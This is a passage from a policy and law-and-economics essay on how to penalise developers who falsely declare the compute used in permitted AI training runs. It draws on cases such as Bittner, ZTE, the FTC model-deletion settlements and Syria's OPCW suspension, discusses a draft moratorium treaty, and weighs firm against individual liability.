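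- Under a no-fault rule, the system saves the laboratory 5% of $60 million, or $3 million, so it isn't worth buying.
- Under a negligence rule, the system saves the full 10% of $60 million, or $6 million, so it is.

A laboratory that could pay the full $200 million would buy the system under either rule. A no-fault penalty is easier to enforce, but it has a drawback when the permit holder is too small to pay the full amount.

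An authority could also make sure that a developer can pay the penalty. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, examined rules that require a party to hold a certain amount of assets or insurance before doing something dangerous. These rules discourage parties who could not pay for the harm they might cause, but may also exclude some whose activity would be worthwhile. Insurance also gives developers less reason to be careful if the insurer cannot see how carefully they count their operations, because it then cannot charge careless developers more. Insurers also generally refuse to cover deliberate fraud. A deposit suits a training permit better. The developer would hand over $500 million before the run and get it back, with interest, after the authority had checked the declaration.

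### What counts as one violation

The most a regulator can demand under a "per violation" maximum depends on what counts as one violation. The US Supreme Court considered this question in the case of Alexandru Bittner. American citizens must file a yearly report of their foreign bank accounts if these hold more than $10,000 in total. Bittner did not know this and filed five years of reports late. The maximum penalty for a violation that was not wilful was $10,000. The government counted each of the 272 accounts in the five reports as a violation and demanded $2.72 million, while Bittner argued that each report was one violation, which made the maximum $50,000.

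In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bittner v. United States* (2023), five justices agreed with Bittner that the ordinary penalty applies per report, not per account. They reasoned that the statute imposed a duty to file a report, and a person either files a correct one or does not, however many mistakes it contains. Congress had referred to individual accounts when it set the penalty for certain wilful violations, at $100,000 or half the balance in the account, whichever is greater. The majority concluded that Congress had deliberately left accounts out of the ordinary penalty.

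Penalising each unreported account separately would also have produced strange results. Someone who innocently failed to report one account holding $10 million would owe at most $10,000, but someone with $10,001 spread across a dozen accounts could owe $120,000. Justice Neil Gorsuch added, in a passage that only one colleague joined, that courts should read unclear penalties in favour of the accused. The criminal part of the law also uses the word "violation", and counting each account there could have exposed a wilful offender in Bittner's position to 1,360 years in prison instead of 25.

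The four dissenters thought each unreported account was a separate violation. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against IRS on Foreign Account Reporting Penalties* (2023) points out that Congress can still choose that rule by writing it into the statute.

For a training permit, the choice of unit can matter more than the amount. Suppose the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The developer in version A of the permit case omits its data generation and restart from three monthly reports and a final declaration, and the authority discovers this 400 days after the first report.

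| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The training run | 1 | $1 million |
| Each false form | 4 | $4 million |
| Each item omitted from each form | 8 | $8 million |
| Each 10^24 undeclared operations | 70 | $70 million |
| Each day without a correction | 400 | $400 million |

Even a penalty counted by day falls short of $500 million. It gives the developer a reason to correct the record quickly, but it doesn't depend on how much the developer hid. Counting by item repeats the problem in Bittner, because a developer that forgot ten small jobs would owe more than one that hid a single enormous run.

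Charging for each undeclared operation ties the penalty to the size of the lie. Under a flat penalty, a developer already hiding a 10% overrun risks no additional penalty by hiding one of 60%. Lawmakers could charge this way and raise the rate to about $7 million per 10^24 operations, which would bring the total in the example close to $500 million.

SB 53 and New York's law do not define what counts as one violation. State courts do not have to follow Bittner when they interpret state law, but a court that adopted its reasoning would probably count violations by document, because both statutes penalise failures to produce compliant documents. An authority might try to get around such a ruling by requiring a separate form for each restart or batch of data. In Bittner, the government told the Supreme Court that it could do something similar with bank accounts, and the Court did not decide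 whether it could.

Requiring more reports may also raise the chance of detection. If four false reports each have an independent 20% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 59%. But if the same mislabelled jobs hide the overrun every time, the chances are not independent, and the later reports may add little to the chance of detection.

### When admitting a breach costs less than hiding it

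A developer that has already exceeded its cap, perhaps by accident, must instead decide whether to admit the overrun or hide it. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, an authority examines people with probability p and imposes a sanction s on those who have done something harmful. Anyone who confesses before being examined pays a smaller sanction, r, and avoids examination. A risk-neutral person confesses if r is no more than p × s.

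If a developer faces a $500 million penalty and a 20% chance of having to pay it, hiding the overrun has an expected cost of $100 million. Admitting it must therefore cost no more than that. If confessing only halved the penalty, the developer would pay $250 million for certain and would do better to keep quiet. The discount has to be at least 1 − p, where p is the chance of having to pay, or 80% here. The False Claims Act's discount is very small by this standard. It reduces the damages multiplier from three to two, which takes a third off the damages, so (ignoring the separate penalties for each claim) confessing is cheaper only if the chance of having to pay is above two in three.

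A large discount for confessing does not have to make breaches more attractive. If r equals p × s, a developer considering exceeding the cap faces an expected cost of $100 million whether or not it plans to confess. The authority saves the cost of investigating those who confess. It can also threaten prison for concealment at little expense, because few people would conceal a breach.

But r, the sanction for an admitted breach, cannot be too low either. If exceeding the cap is worth $100 million and a confession costs $20 million, developers will exceed it and confess. For a deliberate breach, r must be at least the gain and at most p × s. With a $500 million penalty, both limits are $100 million, which leaves no room for error. A penalty of $750 million would let the authority choose anything from $100 million to $150 million. The sanction for an accidental overrun could be lower, if the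 authority can tell that it was an accident.

Developers might also confess to a small breach to hide a large one. Suppose admitting a 10% overrun costs $20 million and admitting a 60% overrun costs $100 million. A developer with the larger overrun saves $80 million by confessing to the smaller one, if it is not caught. If the authority audits one in five of the developers that admit to small overruns, and its audits are accurate, the total penalty for a false confession must be at least $420 million to deter this. Kaplow and Shavell found that an authority should most often examine people who report no breach, and should not examine those who admit the most serious breach at all.

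Confessing is much less attractive if the developer loses its model by doing so. Suppose the model is worth $100 million and the authority takes it away whether the developer confesses or an investigator finds the overrun. Hiding the overrun then carries a 20% chance of losing $600 million (the model plus a $500 million penalty), for an expected cost of $120 million. Confessing costs $100 million before any fine, so the fine for confessing can be no more than $20 million if the developer is to come forward. If the model is worth more than $125 million, the developer will hide the overrun even if there is no fine for confessing. An authority that wants confessions could let a developer that confesses keep some restricted use of the model, or it could raise the penalty for hiding the overrun.

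Kaplow and Shavell gave three reasons why people still fail to report themselves. The discount may be too small, they may underestimate the risk or not realise that they have broken a rule, or they may know that they are unlikely to be caught. The developer in version B does not know that its total is wrong, so no discount can make it report the error until someone points it out. And a developer that keeps all its own logs may have good reason to think its chance of detection is well below the average that the authority used to set the discount.

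### Penalties that grow with the size of the lie

An authority could replace a fixed penalty with one that increases the further a declaration is from the truth. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) tests a penalty of this kind in a simulation, but it covers how companies deploy AI systems, not how they train them.

In the model, a company declares how often its system will face each kind of task. An auditor then tests the system on that mix, so the company can improve its chance of passing by exaggerating the share of easy tasks. Later the regulator sees the real mix and charges a penalty based on a proper scoring rule, a formula under which the truth has the lowest expected penalty. The rule adds up the squared differences between the declared and actual shares. If the real mix is 60% easy and 40% hard and the company declares 80% and 20%, the sum is 0.08. If it declares 70%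 and 30%, the sum is 0.02, so halving the exaggeration cuts the extra penalty to a quarter.

The simulation covered 500 invented cases, each with eight kinds of task. Failure rates for the tasks ranged from 1% to 12%, and a system was supposed to fail less than 5% of the time overall. The auditor ran 400 tests and certified the system if it failed no more than 11. Each company chose the declaration that would earn it the most. Certification was worth 1, and the penalty was multiplied by a weight that the regulator set.

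| Penalty weight | Cases in which the truth was the best choice | Chance that a system with too many failures passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 38.0% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 87.6% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 91.4% | 0.2% |

Moderate penalties removed most of the dangerous lies, but not every lie. In the median case, a penalty weight of 1.33 was enough to make the truth the best choice, while one case needed 939. deVadoss also proved that, under fairly general conditions, no finite weight makes a company perfectly truthful. As a lie gets smaller, its benefit shrinks in proportion to its size but the penalty shrinks with the square of its size, so a company always gains from some small exaggeration.

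These results assume that the regulator eventually sees the real mix of tasks, but a permit authority has no such view of how compute is used. The penalty would also need adjusting before use, because even honest companies pay it. A truthful company with eight equally common kinds of task would have an expected score of 0.875, so at a weight of 10 it would owe almost nine times what certification was worth. The regulator could subtract that amount, which it can calculate from the real mix.

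Under a hard compute cap, the small lies that a squared penalty fails to deter may be the ones that matter. If the cap were 10^26 operations, a developer that used 1.01 × 10^26 and declared 0.99 × 10^26 would be wrong by only 2% but would hide a breach. A graded penalty would therefore need a large fixed amount added for any misstatement that conceals a total above the cap.

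## Sanctions other than fines and prison: withdrawn permits, deleted models and treaty measures

An authority that discovers a false declaration can withdraw the developer's permit, cut off its supply of chips, bar it from government contracts or order it to delete the model. These measures work best during the training run, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. They also depend on a government that wants declarations to be accurate. When Syria's government hid chemical weapons, other countries took away its vote in the chemical weapons treaty organisation, but it continued to hide them until it fell from power.

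### Taking away what the lie won

Fines and prison sentences punish offenders for what they did. Withdrawing a permit or deleting a model is meant to take away what the offender gained from a false declaration, or the means of making another. US procurement rules explicitly make this distinction, allowing agencies to exclude a dishonest supplier to protect the government but not to punish the supplier.

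Whether a sanction is civil or criminal can determine whether a later prosecution is allowed. In Hudson v. United States (1997), federal regulators had fined three bankers and barred them from banking, and prosecutors then charged them over the same loans. The Supreme Court allowed the prosecution because the earlier sanctions were civil. By the same reasoning, an authority could withdraw a developer's permit at once without blocking a later criminal case.

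Taking back the gain isn't enough on its own if the authority misses most lies, so it needs a penalty as well.

### Suspending or withdrawing the permit

American nuclear law is a useful model. The regulator can revoke a reactor licence for any "material false statement" in the application. The Virginia Electric and Power Company had not told the regulator about evidence of a geological fault at the site of its North Anna plant, and in 1978 a federal appeals court held that an omission could count as a material false statement, even without proof that the company knew its statement was false. But the regulator had only imposed a small fine, and the plant went ahead. Revoking a licence is hard to justify once a company has spent years building something that people need.

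For a training run, the timing matters even more. In version A of the permit case, the developer deliberately left its data generation and an abandoned restart out of its total. Suppose those two items came first. They used 0.7 × 10^26 operations, so the developer would reach its cap of 1.0 × 10^26 with the main run only a third complete. If the authority discovered the omission then, it could stop the run, and the developer would have spent about $112 million on computing without a finished model. If the authority discovered it after the run, withdrawing permission to train would achieve nothing. The permit should therefore also cover keeping, using and releasing the model.

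American agencies must normally warn a licence holder in writing and give it a chance to comply before starting to withdraw its licence. The Administrative Procedure Act makes exceptions for wilful breaches and for threats to public health or safety. Version A would qualify as wilful. In version B, where the developer miscounted in good faith, the authority would have to rely on the safety exception. A training run can finish in three months, so a permit law should let the authority suspend a permit first and hold the hearing within days.

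A mistaken suspension that idled 25,000 H100s would cost $1.2 million a day at $2 per chip-hour. Staff and customers would bear some of the loss, as would patients if the exemption was for medical research. Suspension would still harm them less than withdrawal, because the authority can reverse it.

### Cutting off chips and government contracts

Belfield proposes that only developers that accept oversight should be able to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. Governments would halt any frontier training run that a developer had not reported in advance, and could impose sanctions on the developer and the data centre according to how culpable each was. The risk of sanctions would give cloud companies a reason to question a customer's figures.

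In version A, losing access to chips would prevent the developer's next large run, but it wouldn't take away the finished model, which needs far fewer chips to operate than to train. The loss could also cut off customers whose services run in the same data centre. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so an authority might spare those customers by requiring slower cables instead. The developer could still generate more training data, though, because that also involves running a finished model.

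The Chinese telecoms company ZTE lost its supply of American chips because it lied to a regulator. ZTE had admitted to illegal exports to Iran and told the US Commerce Department that it had disciplined the employees involved. In April 2018 the department found that ZTE had paid nearly all of them their full bonuses, and it barred American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. Within a month ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations. President Trump objected that the ban was eliminating too many Chinese jobs, and by July the department had lifted it. In return ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board. The ban was effective, but the government wasn't willing to keep it in place for the full seven years.

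The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued that ban, a denial of export privileges, under general export rules that also cover false statements. Under *Part 719* of its chemical weapons rules, however, BIS can deny export privileges only to someone convicted under section 229 of the federal criminal code, which covers making, possessing or using chemical weapons. A company that only lied in a chemical declaration could not lose its export privileges under those rules.

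A permit law should follow the general export rules on this point, though the effect would be uneven. A foreign developer that depended on American chips could lose almost everything, while an American developer that bought its chips at home would suffer mainly if it had data centres abroad.

Exclusion from federal contracts usually lasts no more than three years. Agencies can normally let existing contracts continue, and an agency head can make an exception for a compelling reason. The developer in version A might lose hundreds of millions of dollars in new business. But an agency that relied on its models would have to switch to one of a handful of rivals, so the most important suppliers would be likely to get an exception. Exclusion would have no effect on the revenue of a developer with no government customers.

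### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has obtained orders to delete AI models in several cases about personal data.

Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they switched the feature on. According to the FTC, the feature was on by default for most users, and Everalbum used some of their photos to train software that it sold to other companies. It had also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete those photos and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

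A year later WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The government alleged that WW had collected children's data without properly informing parents or getting their consent. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any algorithms built with the data.

Both companies settled, so neither case established that the FTC could force an unwilling company to delete a model. Deletion may not have harmed Everalbum much, because the company, by then renamed Paravision, said it had already released a newer model that did not use the photos.

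In version A, deleting the model would take away the developer's main gain. The order would need to cover the training data too, which took 0.4 × 10^26 undeclared operations to generate. If the developer kept the data, it could train a replacement under a new permit and still benefit from the lie. The order should also cover copies of the model saved partway through the run and any smaller models trained on the main model's answers.

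The authority would then have to check whether the developer had obeyed. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, but such a statement is a weak safeguard when a company has already filed a false declaration. Even an inspector who watches the developer erase a disk can't easily prove that no other copy exists. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

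Deleting a model is futile once its developer has published the parameters for download. Scher and colleagues accept this. They estimate that 50 to 100 models trained above their proposed limit of 10^24 operations already existed by mid-2025, and that many were openly available. Their draft treaty would not try to recall these models, but it would ban using more than 10^23 operations to train existing models further, so that people could keep using them but not improve them much.

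An exempted run should therefore carry a ban on releasing the model until the authority has checked the final declaration. This would also protect customers, who would otherwise build products on a model that the authority might later order the developer to delete.

### Duties to correct, and a discount for doing so

A developer that discovers an error in its declaration should have to report it. American export rules treat every statement to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as "continuing in effect", so whoever made it must report any later change in a material fact. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to report when later fine-tuning pushes its total over the cap, even if the total it declared was accurate at the time.

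Many regulators also reduce the penalty for companies that come forward. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces US economic sanctions, publishes its formula. For most of its programmes, the legal maximum per violation is about $378,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC starts from these amounts and then adjusts them for factors such as cooperation:

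| Type of case | Company reports itself | Company does not report itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Half the value of the transaction, up to about $189,000 | An amount that rises with the value of the transaction, up to about $378,000 |
| Egregious | Half the legal maximum | The legal maximum |

If this formula treated the undeclared computation in the permit case as one transaction, that transaction would be worth about $79 million at $2 per chip-hour. Version A would surely be egregious, so the starting penalty would be $158 million, or $79 million if the developer reported itself. With a one-in-five chance of having to pay, keeping quiet would cost the developer about $32 million on average, so the 50% discount would not persuade it to confess. If version B counted as an ordinary case, the penalty would be about $378,000, or half that with a voluntary report. A company of this size would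 hardly notice either amount, but it would have little reason to hide an honest mistake.

OFAC gives no credit for a disclosure that is false, misleading or materially incomplete, and normally none if a government agency already knows about the violation. The first rule discourages a developer from confessing to a small overrun to hide a large one. In 2023 BIS announced it would treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as a reason to increase the penalty.

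### Whether leniency invites the first lie

Critics of leniency can argue that a reduced penalty for confessing makes lying safer, because a developer can file a false total, watch for signs of an investigation and confess only if one seems likely.

The objection is right about some schemes. In the earlier example, a developer gains $100 million by lying and has a one-in-five chance of paying a $500 million penalty, so the expected penalty of $100 million is just enough to deter the lie. If the developer could settle for $100 million by confessing, and half the time would get enough warning to confess before the authority caught it, its expected penalty would fall to $60 million (a 10% chance of paying $500 million and a 10% chance of paying $100 million), and lying would become profitable.

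A developer that confesses because it has learned of an investigation should get no discount. In this example, any penalty below the full $500 million for such a confession would make the lie worthwhile. The False Claims Act already withholds its reduction from defendants who know of an investigation. Unannounced audits and secret tips from informants also help, because they give the developer no warning.

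An early confession is different, because the developer gives up as much by confessing as it gains from the lie. Any time limit for confessing should run from the date the developer discovers the error, so that an honest mistake like the one in version B can still qualify. An authority may find that date hard to prove.

### When a government makes or protects the false declaration

All these sanctions depend on the government being willing to enforce them. A government that runs a secret project, or protects a company that does, will not withdraw its own permit or prosecute its own officials. Other countries then have to act, which can be difficult, as it was with Syria.

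Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, during its civil war and under pressure over poison gas attacks. Bashar al-Assad's government declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. According to DW, the OPCW, the Convention's international body, believed there were another 100. The problem for inspectors was these undeclared sites. They could deal with the sites Syria had declared, and OPCW (2026) confirms that they verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

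In 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017, more than three years after Syria had supposedly declared all its weapons. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks and any remaining weapons, and to resolve the outstanding questions about its original declaration, but Syria did none of these things.

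In April 2021 the OPCW's member states suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the organisation (OPCW, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons*, 2021). Eighty-seven countries voted in favour, 34 abstained and 15 voted against, including Russia, China and Iran, according to the Oman Observer. It was the first such suspension since the organisation began work in 1997 (Quinn and Masterson, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, 2021).

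The suspension was a sanction for more than misreporting. Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, stresses that it followed findings about the use of chemical weapons, not a technical dispute over incomplete documents. Syria remained a member with all its obligations and could still attend meetings. Member states later took a more practical measure, agreeing to restrict transfers of chemicals to Syria, partly because its declaration was still inaccurate and incomplete (OPCW, 2023).

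Neither measure made Assad's government tell the truth. After it fell in December 2024, the new authorities opened sites and records to inspectors, and in June 2026 they added facilities, munitions and storage sites to the original declaration. On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Newsday describes the decision as a reward for Syria's engagement and its willingness to destroy stockpiles that Assad's government had hidden.

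Syria had not met the conditions set in 2021. Abdulghany reports that 19 of the 26 issues raised by OPCW staff were still unresolved at the end of June. The member states had made an early return possible the previous November by letting the Council take progress into account, though OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) states that this sets no precedent. This flexibility rewarded a government that was correcting its predecessor's lies, but a government that is still lying might hope for similar terms in return for partial cooperation.

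One case can't show that suspension never works, but a government that expected a secret training run to give it a lasting military advantage would probably accept losing its vote rather than give up the run. Restricting its supply of chips would be a more serious threat.

### What the moratorium proposals provide

The draft agreement published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute contains strong measures against dangerous AI development but very little on false declarations. A Coalition Technical Body would run the system under an Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China. The technical body could approve exceptions for purposes such as medical technology, even for training runs above 10^24 operations, which the agreement would generally ban.

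| Situation | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| A developer's government does not give inspectors enough access to data before a run | "Grounds for denying the training run" |
| A country discovers a run above the thresholds | It must report the run and halt it until the technical body approves |
| Inspectors can't establish what chips are being used for | The chips "must be powered off" |
| Someone reveals a violation, including "falsification of declarations" | Protection from retaliation, and asylum |
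| The Executive Council finds that a country broke the agreement | More monitoring, surrender of AI hardware, calls for sanctions, or a recommendation of "Protective Actions" |
| A developer declares a false total | No specific sanction |

The draft mentions falsified declarations only in its clause on whistleblowers. It requires each country to create penalties for restricted research that are "proportionate to the severity of the violation" and strong enough to deter violations, but this duty doesn't extend to false reports about training. None of its 15 articles sets a standard for the declarant's state of mind, reduces the penalty for correcting an error or expressly requires the deletion of a model produced by an illegal training run.

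The rule on powering off chips partly makes up for this, because inspectors would not have to prove that anyone had lied. If they could not verify a developer's figures, the developer would lose the use of its chips until they could. This gives developers a good reason to keep clear records, although it would also penalize a company whose records were honest but messy.

Another clause could be much harsher. If AI development breaks the training limits without explicit authorisation, countries must assume that it has "the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A run that exceeded its approved exception would arguably meet that description, and the clause makes no allowance for good faith, so it could cover version B as well as version A. The draft allows countries to respond to such development with cyberattacks or military strikes on AI hardware. These must be necessary, proportionate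 and normally a last resort, which should rule them out for a counting error. The draft offers few measures against the developer itself that fall between an unspecified national penalty and an airstrike.

In a dispute between countries, the one accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with the 90 days that Syria received. But the Executive Council acts only by consensus, and the draft does not exclude a member from decisions about its own conduct, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The other could still take protective action on its own if it had credible evidence, and the Council would review that action afterwards. These two countries are the most able to carry out a secret frontier run, and enforcement against them would depend mainly on what each feared the other might do.

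In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) acknowledges that the agreement does not specify enforcement in detail and suggests that penalties for illegal research could include prison. He also proposes that AI organisations regularly submit statements from several employees, perhaps five or more from different divisions, that no restricted research is under way. A similar requirement for training compute would make version A harder to carry out, because more people would have to lie.

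Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement relies on trade instead of force. A country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its system for regulating frontier AI. A government that protected a developer's false declarations would risk losing that certification, and every developer in the country would then lose access to imports of these chips. This would put pressure on governments that import their chips, but much less on the United States, whose companies design most of these chips, or on China as it builds up its own production.

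## Individuals or firms: the arguments about who must be liable

A company files a training declaration, but people count the operations and decide what to write. If the total is false, the law can penalise the company, the people responsible, or both. Penalising only the company can work if the fine is large enough and employees' interests match the company's. Otherwise the law also has to penalise individuals, although personal penalties can't make up for a company fine that is far too small.

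### The case for punishing people

The argument for individual liability has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People decide what goes into a declaration.
2. They respond to costs that they bear personally.
3. A fine on the company falls mainly on its shareholders.
4. The company will not pass enough of that cost on to the people who decide.
5. Firm liability alone therefore does not deter false declarations.

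In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on the Character Theory of Corporate Punishment*, the law professor interviewed similarly argues that fining a company spreads the cost among everyone with a stake in it and fails to target the incentives of the few people who could have prevented the crime.

In *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) say that shareholders may treat penalties as a cost of doing business if misconduct earns more than it costs. A company also can't go to prison. In an essay on the same research, they note that the California utility PG&E paid $3.4 million in fines after pleading guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter over wildfires. An individual can spend a year or more in prison for one count.

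### Whether people decide, and what they respond to

Several people often share the decision about what goes into a declaration. One engineer labels the jobs on the cluster, another adds them up, a lawyer interprets the permit and an officer signs the form. In version A of the permit case, where staff deliberately left out two items, investigators can look for whoever made that choice. In version B, the false total came from an accounting method that everyone involved thought was right. The case for individual liability is weaker in version B, because the company can fix a bad method more easily than any one employee can.

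Most people fear losing their money or their freedom, but they may care about other things more. An executive who believes a rival's model would endanger the world might risk prison to finish first. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, also warn that employees are not always rational and may not respond to individual liability alone.

Firm liability can influence individuals even if they pay none of the penalty. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022), in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, argue that it is vital for expressing society's condemnation, which helps to deter individuals. If the law punished a few engineers but not the developer they worked for, their colleagues might conclude that the false declaration was a personal failing and not something the company should have prevented.

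### Who really pays a company's fine

Who bears a fine depends on who owns the company. If two founders own and run a start-up, the fine falls mostly on the people who decided what to declare, at least until the start-up runs out of money. This is common in criminal cases. Arlen and Kraakman cite a study that found more than 95% of the companies convicted in American federal courts between 1984 and 1988 were closely held, meaning they had few owners.

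Most owners of a large listed company had no part in the declaration, but they are not always powerless. Coffee (2021), a law professor at Columbia University, points out that institutions such as investment funds now hold much of the stock, and expects high penalties to make them more active. He favours an "equity fine", which a company pays in newly issued shares, reducing the value of every existing share, including those that executives own. Coffee (2022) also argues that ordinary fines seldom affect a company's share price. If so, they are too small to worry shareholders or make them put pressure on managers.

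### Why a correctly fined firm might control its own staff

The economic reply is that the government can leave it to the company to find and punish the right person. If a lie costs the company more than it gains on average, the company has a reason to make its declarations accurate. It can dismiss people who falsify them, withhold bonuses and require several managers to approve each total. It can also find the person responsible more cheaply than a prosecutor could, because it already knows who worked on what.

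Arlen and Kraakman add that the company controls how it pays its employees. A bonus for finishing a training run quickly rewards an employee who hides an overrun. Pay that depends on long-run profits discourages this, because any later fine reduces those profits. A court would struggle to judge whether a pay scheme encourages lying, but a company that is fined for every lie has a reason to find out.

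This reply is persuasive about the company's motives, but it assumes that the company has enough power over its employees. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of shares in a developer worth $500 billion. A $500 million fine reduces the developer's value by 0.1%, so the engineer loses about $2,000. Dismissal is a bigger threat, but a rival may hire a good engineer right away.

### What the state can add

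Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, examined this gap between the harm an employee can cause and the amount an employer can take from the employee. In their main example, an accident would do $500,000 of harm, and its probability is 4% if the employee is careless and 1% if the employee takes care. Taking care costs the employee $2,000 and prevents $15,000 of harm on average, so it is worthwhile.

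The company is liable for the full harm and wants its employee to be careful, but the most it can do is withhold a wage of about $32,000. Taking care reduces the employee's risk of losing that wage by three percentage points, which is worth only about $970 to the employee and isn't enough to make them careful. If the state can also impose a $100,000 fine, the same reduction in risk is worth about $4,000, which is enough.

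Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can collect more from an employee than an employer can, because it can threaten to jail someone who does not pay. An employee facing jail may borrow from friends and relatives, whereas an employer who wins a lawsuit has to find the employee's money. A prison sentence also affects people with no money left to lose. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) likewise treat prison as a second-best option, for cases where a person's limited assets or a legal cap make fines too weak. Imprisonment costs more than a fine because someone has to run the prison and the prisoner's work is lost.

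The same reasoning applies to a lie. As an invented example, suppose a manager who has $2 million in assets can hide an overrun worth $100 million to the developer. Finishing the model would be worth $1 million to the manager in reputation and future pay. The chance of being caught is one in five, and the manager would pay $5 million to avoid prison.

| Consequences if caught | Developer's average result from the lie | Manager's average result from the lie |
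|---|---|---|
| Developer pays $600 million and takes the manager's $2 million | Loses about $20 million | Gains $600,000 |
| The same, but the manager also goes to prison | Loses about $20 million | Loses $400,000 |
| Developer pays only $1 million; manager pays the state $2 million and goes to prison | Gains $99.8 million | Loses $400,000 |
| The same, but the developer gave the manager an extra $500,000 in advance | Gains $99.3 million | Gains $100,000 |

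Individual liability adds most when the penalty on the firm is already large enough to make the firm want a truthful declaration. A developer facing a $600 million fine wants the truth but can't make lying unprofitable for its own manager, and the threat of prison solves that problem. If the fine is only $1 million, the developer stands to gain almost $100 million from a lie and can afford to pay someone $500,000 to take the risk. The threat of prison makes such a person harder to find, and an advance payment would be damaging evidence if investigators found it, but the payment is small compared with the gain.

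Polinsky and Shavell also recommend different standards for firms and employees. The firm should pay for any harm it causes, regardless of fault, so that its prices reflect the harm. Employees should face sanctions only for negligence, because an employee who can avoid a penalty by doing a proper check has a strong reason to do it. If everyone meets the standard and courts make no mistakes, the threat of prison deters negligence and no one is imprisoned.

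In their model, the firm has to pay higher wages to employees who risk a fine, so the state should reduce the firm's liability by the same amount. Arlen and Kraakman would not reduce it for intentional wrongs. A firm that doesn't want its employees to lie need not compensate them for the penalty for lying, since they can avoid it by telling the truth. For a training permit, an executive's fine for a deliberate lie should therefore be in addition to the developer's.

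### Why a firm may avoid looking for its own lies

Under strict liability, a company pays for every wrong, however hard it tried to prevent it. Arlen and Kraakman showed that this rule can work against its purpose, because a company that investigates itself may find evidence that the authority can use against it.

In their example, the staff of a company that doesn't monitor them commit five wrongs, each with a one-in-five chance of detection. With monitoring, they commit three, but the chance of detecting each rises to one in two. The company therefore expects to pay one fine without monitoring and one and a half with it, so raising the fine makes monitoring even less attractive.

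Suppose the fine is $500 million and monitoring costs $20 million. The company would expect to pay $500 million if it did nothing and $770 million if it monitored, even though monitoring prevents two of the five wrongs. These figures assume the wrongs bring the company no profit. If they are profitable, the company has even less reason to look for them.

Arlen and Kraakman propose setting a high penalty and reducing it for companies that monitor their staff, investigate suspicions and report what they find. In the example, the fine for a company that monitors would have to fall below $320 million, a reduction of at least 36%. The company must still pay something, or it would have too little reason to prevent wrongs. They recommend that this remaining penalty equal the harm divided by the chance of detection.

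Such a reduction also makes a company's warnings to its staff more believable. Employees may doubt that managers will check the usage logs or report a colleague, since doing so could expose the company to a fine. The warning is credible if failing to check would cost the company more than checking.

Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties can similarly discourage monitoring within professional firms, challenging the belief that the threat of ruin gives companies a strong reason to prevent misconduct. A developer that would lose its permit and its best model over any false total might likewise prefer not to audit its own logs. Critics of corporate criminal liability raise a separate concern about the damage a conviction can do, citing the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen.

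Admati and colleagues are much less favourable to reduced penalties. In their model, companies accept a discount only when it makes cooperating more profitable than not cooperating, but the discount can also make the earlier misconduct more profitable. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs* (2026) describes a New York federal prosecutors' programme in which companies that report themselves avoid prosecution and financial penalties, even if the press has already exposed the misconduct. Admati and colleagues prefer mandatory monitoring, audited reports and rewards for whistleblowers.

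The two positions are closer than they look, because Admati and colleagues assume that penalties are too weak to make misconduct unprofitable, whereas Arlen and Kraakman keep a substantial penalty even for companies that do everything right. A permit law could require developers to compare their declared totals with overall chip use, and penalize them more if they did not. It could also reduce the penalty for developers that report an error, provided that the remaining penalty still took away the gain.

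### Indemnities, insurance and pay

Making an executive personally liable achieves little if someone else pays. Companies often buy insurance for their managers or indemnify them, which means promising to cover their legal costs and sometimes their penalties. They can also give a manager more shares. If a lie would raise a developer's value by $100 million, a manager with 1% of the shares would gain $1 million. Doubling that stake would add another $1 million, enough to offset a one-in-five chance of a $5 million personal fine. Admati and colleagues found that such adjustments can partly or fully cancel the deterrent effect of fines on managers.

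Polinsky and Shavell would allow insurance and indemnities if the firm's and the employee's liability add up to the harm, because the parties then bear the full cost of being less careful. A permit authority could rarely be confident that liability matches harm, because little is known about how much harm a prohibited run would cause or how likely it is to be caught.

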